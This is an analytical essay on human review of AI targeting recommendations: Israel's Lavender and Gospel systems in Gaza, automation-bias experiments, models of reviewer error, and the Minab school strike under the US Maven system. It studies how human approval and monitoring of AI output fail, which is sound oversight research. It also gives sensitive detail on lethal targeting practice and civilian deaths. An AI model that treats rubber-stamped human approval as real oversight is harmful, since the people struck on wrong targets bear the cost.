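A house where ten people lived before the war would count as five if half the neighbourhood had left. The formula can undercount in a war because people who flee tend to crowd together. On 16 November 2023 a strike hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. Sixteen people had lived there before the war, but relatives had moved in and 52 people were there at the time. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. The formula could have produced a number above 16 only if the sector had gained residents, but the neighbourhood had largely emptied.

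A soldier told the Post that one version of the software used traffic-light colors. It showed green for a building with an estimated occupancy of 25% or less, which was enough to pass the case to a commander, who decided whether to bomb. A commander who saw only the green light could not have noticed a house like the Malakas'.

### The military's reply

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejects the central claims. In a statement to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules. It also said that officers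 assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm individually for each target, that most of its munitions are precision-guided, and that it has no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

A few days after Abraham's article, the military spokesman Nadav Shoshani added that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every intelligence target. He described the commander's decision to attack as a separate process from the analyst's work (UPI, 2024).

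The IDF (2024) described the procedure in more detail that June. A trained and authorised analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after hearing from other specialists. The analyst cannot identify someone as a target solely because he appears in Lavender, or a building solely because the Gospel suggested it, however accurate the tools are. The commander must assess proportionality for each strike rather than for a category of targets. The military updated this explanation in October 2026 and still stands by it.

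These statements mostly describe what the rules require, and they could all be true even if some officers worked differently in October 2023. Elliott (2024), a war crimes researcher, suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the military may be describing how it designed the tools and the process, while the intelligence officers describe what people did with them under pressure. Elliott also notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second review.

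Elliott's supporting argument about speed is weaker. The air force said it hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty to review targets at any one time. But those strikes came before the reported permission to adopt Lavender's lists, and many of the targets probably came from files that officers had vetted before the war. A former US military lawyer objected in a reply to the article that not every target file needs a lawyer and that Elliott trusted unnamed sources too readily.

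Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, says that lawyers and commanders sometimes rejected targets the software had proposed and sent them back. It is unclear how often this happened, or whether they rejected any junior militants as targets in the first weeks of the war.

The military's denial that it uses any predictive system is the hardest part of its reply to believe. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff rank the results and set a threshold, and stressed that people make the final decisions. Three people familiar with the systems told the Post that Lavender gives each person a score. But the Times's sources describe Lavender as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses, which is closer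 to the military's version. Whether Lavender is called a predictive system or a database matters less to the question of human approval than whether an officer who found a name in it had to look any further.

### What other soldiers said about verification

How officers verified a target varied by unit, at least eight officers told the Times. In one common method, software first compared the location of a phone with its owner's home address. If they roughly matched, the system recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to work out whether they had found the wanted man. Some officers would confirm someone as a militant only if they heard him talk about his own part in Hamas's military wing, so they had a source of information besides the listing.

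Three officers said that other units counted a man as a confirmed militant just because Lavender listed him. The military told the Times that this was never policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Six officers said that the databases sometimes held outdated information, which made such reliance more dangerous.

The Post's sources describe a standard for confirming targets that fell in stages. Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and then a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Two people said the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the outset of the war. A soldier said some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Another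 person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. One source accepted halving the work in wartime, but complained that "they sometimes cut all the work".

The Post reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel took from three minutes to five hours, at least nine times as long as B.'s 20 seconds. Both accounts could be true if B.'s unit was among the fastest or if junior militants got the shortest reviews. One of Abraham's sources defended shorter reviews for junior militants, saying that officers should spend their time on senior commanders, not junior fighters.

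Commanders wanted large numbers of targets. The air force used up much of its pre-war list of vetted targets within days, and five officers told the Times that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of new ones each day. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets. A reservist whom the London Review of Books calls David said that his surveillance unit, which had not picked targets before, became a targeting unit when the war began. Its commander wanted to show success, and the unit lowered its standards. Many of the people it had been watching had no part in Hamas's military operations.

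### The Gospel and the dispute over accuracy

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other physical sites as targets. It draws on intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks, and produces coordinates for suspected tunnels, rockets and other military targets. According to the Post, an analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank, the military's standing list of places and people to attack. A former military leader said the software could spot small changes in years of satellite images, such as signs of a buried rocket launcher, and do a week's work in 30 minutes.

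Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, boasted that analysts had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. In November 2023, the military announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in under four weeks, or about 460 a day. The Post puts the staff of the targeting centre at about 300 soldiers working around the clock. If each worked eight hours a day, they had about five hours of staff time per target. This estimate is generous, since not all of them vetted targets and Lavender's list added to the work, but it suggests that the number of building targets did not by itself force anyone to decide in seconds. The very short reviews seem to have come from the effort to kill tens of thousands of junior militants.

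Officers had argued for years about how far to trust the software. An internal audit found that some Arabic-processing systems misinterpreted important slang. People familiar with an audit of one language tool said it was less accurate than a human officer. Hamas members often said "batikh", or watermelon, when they meant a bomb, and the software could not distinguish these coded conversations from ones about fruit. Meanwhile, Unit 8200 cut its Arabic specialists. By 7 October, 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technical jobs, twice the share of a decade earlier.

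Former officials also told the Post that intelligence reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. An analyst could open the underlying information, but a commander reading the report could not tell which findings to treat with more caution. This weakens the military's argument based on its two approvals. The second officer could refuse, but may not have known that the case rested on a prediction. A superior would also have had trouble overruling an analyst for relying only on Lavender if the report did not disclose that reliance.

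The military told the Post that its tools had made the process more accurate and reduced civilian harm. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America argued that finding enemy forces faster makes a war shorter and less deadly. Mimran, who supports the use of AI by Western armies, called it a game-changer for pace but not for quality. In an analysis for RUSI, Sylvia likewise finds that Israel used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy.

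### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation published in February 2025, reports another source of error. The military made heavy use of commercial tools to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, and an intelligence officer had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. A person's profile shows when and whom he called, but an officer must take an extra step to hear the recording or read a translation. The military says that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, and that analysts, together with high-ranking officers, examine targets independently. That examination would not catch a translation error if the analyst read only the translation.

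+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a classified database of 47,653 people whom Israeli military intelligence considers active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The military confirmed that the database exists. It holds more names than the 37,000 that Lavender marked at its peak, so the size of Lavender's list does not by itself prove that the software marked too many people. Comparing the two lists name by name would be much more informative, though military intelligence may have made mistakes too.

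Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026) reports that 24 Israeli intelligence personnel, four times as many as Abraham interviewed, have broken military secrecy for *NAZA*, a documentary about to be released globally. They describe how the military used automated software and authorised civilian deaths in advance. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu is demanding criminal indictments. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI made a mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. This interpretation fits the accounts of officers who approved each name individually without examining the case against it.

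### What is well supported and what is not

The claim that the military raised its limits on civilian deaths has the best support, because reporters saw military records and the military acknowledges that it changed its rules of engagement. There is also good evidence that officers were under pressure to find targets and that verification varied between units. Three separate investigations found witnesses who said that a Lavender listing was sometimes enough. The witnesses are anonymous and some may have spoken to more than one outlet, so adding up the totals could count some people twice. It is still credible that this happened in some units, and the military's denial that it was policy does not contradict that.

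The 20-second figure comes only from B., as does the figure of dozens of targets a day. Several of Abraham's sources and one of the Post's described the check that a target was male. Abraham also attributes the 90% figure to more than one source, but nobody has published the sample or criteria behind it.

It is also uncertain how long the fastest approvals went on. Abraham's sources said permission to adopt Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war. One source, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. If both accounts are right, the permission came just as the bombing it was meant for ended. Another source said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the target list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. The 20-second check could have applied to a few hundred strikes or to many thousands.

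The military could answer most of this from its files. If Israel's targeting software keeps logs like those of Utah's warrant system, they would show how long officers spent on each name and how many names they rejected. The target files would show what evidence officers had besides the Lavender listing. The number of militants among the dead would be harder to establish, because the military, according to Abraham's sources, stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior targets to save time.

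## What a short review can and cannot catch

Suppose software nominates 1,000 people for attack and 100 of the nominations are wrong. That is the error rate Israeli intelligence staff reportedly found when they sampled Lavender's output. An officer then reviews every name. If $e$ is the share of nominations that are wrong, $d$ the officer's detection rate and $f$ the share of right nominations that the officer rejects, the share of approved targets that are wrong is

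$$w = \frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d) + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

The numerator is the wrong nominations that get past the officer, and the denominator is everything the officer approves.

| Reviewer | $d$ | $f$ | Wrong names approved | Right names rejected | Wrong share of approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10.0% |
| Refuses one in ten at random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90 | 90 | 10.0% |
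| Catches one error in ten | 0.1 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 9.1% |
| Catches half the errors | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50 | 45 | 5.5% |
| Catches nine errors in ten | 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 45 | 1.2% |

Random refusals shorten the list without making it more accurate. A reviewer who catches one error in ten barely improves it, and even one who catches half the errors leaves more than one wrong target in every 20. The formula counts only mistaken targets, not the relatives and neighbours whom a strike on a correctly identified man may kill.

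In two experiments, reviewers caught fewer than half of the planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that doctors in a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors, including 55% of the largest but only 29% of the smallest. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. An officer who matched the experts' overall rates would approve a list that was still 6.5% wrong.

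### Twenty seconds or an hour

Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people at its peak. Reviewing each of them for 20 seconds would take one officer about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Reviewing each for an hour would take 37,000 hours, which a staff of 300, the reported size of the Israeli targeting centre, could complete in just over two weeks if it did nothing else. These figures are illustrative, because the military did not strike everyone Lavender marked.

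Short reviews take little time for each error they catch. Suppose a 20-second check of each name finds 10 of the 100 errors in a list of 1,000, and an hour's review of each name finds 50. The short check then takes 33 minutes of work per error found, and the long one takes 20 hours. But the long review also keeps 40 more wrongly marked people off the list, which could save their lives, and it takes about 25 extra hours, or three working days, for each of them.

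The officer known as B., who gave the 20-second figure, said he reviewed dozens of names a day. Even 100 names at 20 seconds each would take only about 33 minutes. He probably had other duties, but by his own figures, the number of names does not explain why he worked that fast.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite The Washington Post's investigation and think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. The shortest review the Post reported was three minutes. At that rate, reviewing 37,000 names would take 1,850 hours. But one of the Post's sources said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, so the investigation does not rule out very short checks.

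### Errors that more time will not reveal

A check that the target is a man can catch only the errors that involve women. It would have caught about half of Lavender's errors if the software had picked its wrong names at random from the population, but by B.'s account, most of them came from phones that had passed from one man to another. The 10% detection rate in the example is a guess, but the true rate was probably low. The check also rejects almost no real militants, which may help to explain why officers kept it when they dropped others.

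A longer review would not reveal that a phone had changed hands if the officer and the software relied on the same outdated record. If 60% of errors leave no trace in the officer's material, the officer can catch at most 40% of them. At least 6% of the approved targets will then be wrong, even if the officer spends all day on each one.

Separate information solves only part of this problem, because people and software can find the same cases difficult. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of breast screening, where the lesions that radiologists struggle to diagnose are also hard for AI.

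Omissions are usually even harder to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI-drafted legal documents, points out that a reviewer can look up a citation but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. This is slightly too strong as a general rule, since the doctors in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as other errors, presumably because they knew what a good reply should contain. An intelligence officer seldom knows enough about a stranger in Gaza to notice what is missing from the stranger's file.

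In targeting, the software may omit another target or another explanation of the evidence. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap", in which the software filters out competing hypotheses and shows the commander a single best target. A commander who sees five options and gives too much weight to the first can still be talked out of it, but nobody can weigh options the software doesn't show.

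A second approver helps only by catching errors the first one missed. Two officers who each catch half the errors would together catch 75% if their misses were independent, but only 50% if they missed the same ones. The value of the Israeli military's second approval therefore depends on whether the commander sees anything the intelligence officer did not.

### How automation bias arises

Reviewers can also miss visible errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no warning.

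Reviewers miss errors partly because they learn to be careless when a reliable machine gives them little to find. They also miss errors because they think the machine is good at the task. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people helped by a biased AI accepted noticeably wrong advice and kept making the same errors after the researchers took the AI away.

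Groups can also defer to faulty software. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes an experiment in which some flight crews received automated cues and others used a paper checklist. When the cues were wrong, the crews with automated cues followed them more often and talked less before deciding than the crews with paper. A chain of approvers may lose some of its value in the same way if each assumes that the software has settled the question.

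In two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot can select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the accidents partly to failures in its automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. But they describe a cascade of both human and machine failures, and established practice was to default to the automated settings. The crews' psychology was therefore at most part of the cause, since the organisation had already decided how far they should rely on the machine.

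Distrusting a system when it is right can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The military reportedly expected officers to treat Lavender's output as an order, so automation bias poorly describes B.'s account from Gaza. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a different problem. If standing procedures require people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, they argue, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures. Training reviewers to be sceptical would do little if they were instructed not to check.

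### Experiments with targeting tasks

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot said that it was fallible.

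When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their identification 58% of the time, and the 423 online participants in the second did so 67% of the time. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41%, which is below chance, in the second. A lifelike body made no difference to the robot's influence, and a plain text box was nearly as persuasive as a talking humanoid. Participants reversed their answers mostly when they were unsure. Those who did so had rated their initial confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept their answers.

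Horowitz and Kahn ran a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice that was right or wrong at random. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as thoroughly tested or still in testing. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure measures influence, because it includes switches from wrong answers to right ones. On average, participants had got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, little better than guessing, so many had no good reason to prefer their own answer.

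In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to determine the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians.

These percentages seem to understate the problem, because they appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 524 easier rounds with advice, right or wrong. The researchers counted 516. For rounds with wrong advice only, they used a statistical model to estimate the chance of following it, which was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. The cadets still did much better, but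 they had also got 77% of their practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians. The model adjusts for this difference, but it cannot separate the effect of military training from other differences between West Point cadets and civilians.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which they call algorithm aversion. If the count includes every round, many of these people already had the right answer and kept it, which would make the figure nearly worthless as a measure of distrust.

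| Reviewers | Evidence they could check | How often they gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, 135 people | A brief memory | 58% of disagreements |
| Holbrook and colleagues, 423 people | A brief memory | 67% of disagreements |
| Kahn and colleagues, 702 civilians | Visible features and a guide | About 18% of rounds with wrong advice |
| Kahn and colleagues, 236 cadets | Visible features and a guide | About 8% of rounds with wrong advice |

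The measures are not identical, and a talking robot may be more persuasive than a line in a survey. But the most plausible explanation for the gap is that people could check the aircraft against a guide, while Holbrook's participants could check the robot only against a fading memory. An officer who has a name, a score and no other evidence is closer to Holbrook's participants.

*Black Box Warfare* uses a much more realistic setup. In two experiments, 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The researchers found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the paper's three authors, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants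 were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, and that more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky also complains, fairly, that legal scholars have repeated the claim of automation bias in targeting without testing it.

The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a colleague's. It is weaker evidence about whether they catch mistakes. Someone who approves 60% of strikes proposed by software and 70% of those proposed by people is averse to the algorithm, but might still approve right and wrong proposals at the same rate. The detail that removed the gap made people more willing to accept the software's proposals, which is an improvement only if the proposals were sound. Participants also knew that nobody would die, and they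 had no superior pressing them for more targets.

Attitude surveys have the same limitation. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) found that officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes and remained under some human control. These views are sensible, but people who hold them may still miss an error on a busy night. The evidence on courts comes from real decisions, and it shows only weak signs that judges rely too much on risk scores.

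### Rare errors, workload and experience

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they are looking for nothing else. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them on average, even though the researchers had told them the proportion. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms. People who expect a cell to be healthy need stronger evidence before they call it cancerous.

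A majority vote among seven students slightly increased misses at 10%, because the students were biased in the same direction. In a chain of approval, unlike a majority vote, one refusal can stop a strike, but several officers who all expect the target to be valid can still miss the same error.

The rarity effect reduces the benefit of better software. Suppose that engineers cut the error rate from 10% to 5%, and that the reviewer's detection rate falls from 50% to 30% because there is less to find. With no false rejections, the share of approved targets that are wrong falls from 5.3% to 3.6%. It would have fallen to 2.6% if the detection rate had stayed at 50%. The list has still improved, but the reviewer now contributes less to its accuracy. Automation bias adds to the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias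 errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The effect of workload is harder to isolate in these experiments. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people switched answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, after adjusting for other factors. Those rounds were designed to add pressure, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always came last. Relying on advice is reasonable when identifying features such as the tail are hidden. A heavy caseload probably does harm more simply, by leaving reviewers no time to open a second source.

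Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on their knowledge of AI, their familiarity with it and their experience of using it. Those with the lowest scores had about a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% among people with moderate scores and fell to 16% among those with the highest. A little knowledge may make people overconfident in the technology, though the differences are modest.

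The West Point cadets, who knew more about AI than the civilians, switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described an adviser as thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But in the experiment, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A commander who announces that a system is 90% accurate could have the same effect on junior officers, whether or not the figure is correct.

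Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a 2010 review that found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and found that training and instructions had not prevented it. Seeing the machine fail helps briefly at best. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose finished work sometimes contained a hidden defect. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 if one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they fit a familiar pattern in which people are careful for a while after a fright.

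Routine use of a machine can also weaken the skill a reviewer needs to catch its errors. Gan and Gan describe a study of colonoscopies (bowel examinations) at clinics that introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 22.4% of the time after its introduction, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could explain part of the fall.

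### What raises detection, and what it costs

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the advice gives them an opinion of their own to defend. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people more when they read the summaries before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion. But Holbrook's participants also judged first, and they still usually gave way to the advice. The method seems to work when people have solid evidence for their first judgement and time to examine it. An army that adopted it would lose much of the time the software saved.

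In targeting, the officer also knows the software's recommendation before opening the file, because a name reaches the officer only if the software has marked it. The military could avoid this by mixing in files of people the software had not marked. If these made up half the total, the officer would have to judge every file on its contents, but the reviewing time would double.

Reviewers can also catch more errors by refusing more readily. Gan and Gan use a standard model of signal detection, in which a reviewer's skill $k$ is the ability to tell wrong cases from right ones:

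$$d = \Phi\left(k + \Phi^{-1}(f)\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a position on a bell curve into a probability. With no skill, $k = 0$ and $d = f$, so approval is entirely nominal. In one of their examples, a reviewer who rejects 5% of right cases catches only 21.5% of the wrong ones. The same reviewer catches 50.6% if the organisation tolerates rejecting 20% of right cases. For a list with 10% errors, this change would lower the share of approved targets that are wrong from 8.4% to 6.4%, but the reviewer would reject 180 valid targets in every 1,000 nominations instead of 45. Those rejections would matter less if a refusal sent the file to a slower review instead of closing it.

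Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might stop someone from pressing a button by reflex, but it would do nothing for a name on a target list, since even the reported reviews in Gaza lasted 20 seconds. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who found a defect tended to spend longer on the task and pause more. This could be because time helps people find defects or just because dealing with a defect takes time.

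Regular practice without the software may preserve the skill needed to check it. Gan and Gan cite rules in other professions, such as the requirement that an American airline pilot have made three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft within the past 90 days. An intelligence unit could have its officers build some target files from raw material every month. Each would take as long as files did before the software arrived.

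Planting known errors has the best experimental support of any way to make reviewers expect errors. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for rewards. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in images with known answers and told people immediately whether they had labeled those correctly. When half of the known images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. If an officer had to write "70% sure" instead of just signing, the record would at least show their doubt.

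One planted file for every nine real ones would add 11% to the reviewing time. For 37,000 names, that is about 23 extra hours at 20 seconds per file, or 4,100 at an hour per file. The planted errors need to resemble the real ones, because a reviewer who checks only the target's sex would do very well on a test full of women's names. If the aim is only to measure the detection rate, a hundred planted errors are enough to estimate it to within about ten percentage points, and reviewing them would take 33 minutes at 20 seconds each.

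## Independent information: the Minab school strike and the US campaign in Iran

An officer who has enough time, the power to refuse and the intention to decide well can still approve a strike on a school if everything on the screen derives from one wrong record. A map, a target folder and a written summary will describe a building the same way if they all draw on the same database entry, even though they may look like three separate sources.

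A source works as a check only if it would tend to look different when the recommendation is wrong. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. When a source agrees with a recommendation, the odds that the recommendation is wrong become:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agrees})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{agrees})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{right})}$$

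A copy of the record matches it whether the record is right or wrong, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose instead that the check is a new satellite photo, that 10 of 1,000 targets are really civilian buildings, and that the photo would look military for 95% of the military sites and 20% of the civilian buildings. When the photo matches the record, the chance that the target is civilian falls from 1% to about 0.2%. The photos would reveal eight of the ten civilian buildings, but about 50 military sites would also look civilian.

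On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Most of the evidence so far suggests that the people who approved the target relied on an old record that nobody had corrected.

### Maven and the pace of the campaign

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Its engineers built models that alerted an analyst when something of interest appeared. But even good models did little to help people who had to work across eight disconnected screens, according to *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) by Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The Maven Smart System, made by the American data company Palantir, now combines the work in a single program.

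*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the program works. It combines satellite images, radar and human intelligence, while language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents. It can suggest targets and help rank them, and officers plan a strike by clicking and dragging, including the fuel and munitions. Stanley says the system has over 50,000 users and calls it a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from deployed operators to the President. Sharing one screen makes it easier to coordinate, but it also means that everyone sees the same wrong entry.

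The US reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign, Operation Epic Fury. That is ten times as many as it could process before Maven, according to an analysis in Just Security, a law and national security journal. Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. On 14 May, Stanley told a House subcommittee that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets "in just weeks" with the help of Maven and a second data platform.

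Claims about Maven's speed vary widely. Stanley says it cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but also that the time to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. Bloomberg reported in September that work on lists of proposed targets now takes minutes instead of hours, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). These figures probably describe different steps, and none measures how long a commander spent on a decision.

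A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had much longer for each one, because many people can work at once and much of the list was old. Albergotti's sources say that a fixed site like the one in Minab would normally come from a list compiled by the US over decades, maintained by Central Command (which runs American operations in the Middle East) and scrutinised by military lawyers. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* reports that planners added hundreds of locations to the list in the weeks before the attack. Most of the checking therefore had to happen before the war began, and much of it in a short time.

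Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide whether to strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The accounts of the Minab strike are consistent with this, and they raise the question of what those commanders knew about the building.

### How the school stayed on the target list

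The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school had once been inside the compound. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Livingstone cites in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Albergotti adds that the images also showed a separate entrance, and that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

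American records still listed the building as part of the base. In 2019, one analyst reportedly noticed that it seemed to have become a school and recorded this. But 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026), citing press reports, wrote to the Defense Secretary that the analyst had used a digital tool not connected to the authoritative database from which the military develops its targets. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

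MIDB, the database central to this case, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that MIDB's automated replacement is years behind schedule and that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Government auditors criticised the system in 2020. The images used for the strike were reportedly seven years old.

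Old records produce errors even if every entry was once correct. Suppose, hypothetically, that one military site in 1,000 becomes civilian each year. Among 1,000 targets with seven-year-old records, about seven would now be civilian. The list would be over 99% accurate but could still lead to several strikes on civilian sites. Records on the Iranian navy were also likely to become outdated. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint from The New York Times, reports that the navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database, until President Trump made it one of the war's main targets.

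The missiles struck on 28 February, while children were in class. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. This points to a mistake in choosing the target rather than a stray missile.

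### Reviews and warnings before the strike

Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to the Defense Secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". A validation board takes the description of a target as given, and a naval base is a permitted target in war, so a board could follow the procedure and still confirm a school described as a naval base every time.

Vetting, the optional check on whether the description is true, could have exposed the error, but it remains unclear whether anyone ordered it for this site. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first strikes of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence.

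Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Albergotti's sources. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. The software would have been most useful to a reviewer who suspected nothing, but it was used only after someone became suspicious. Albergotti notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

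A later account makes it seem much less likely that the commanders were simply misled by the information on their screens. CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen writes that two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

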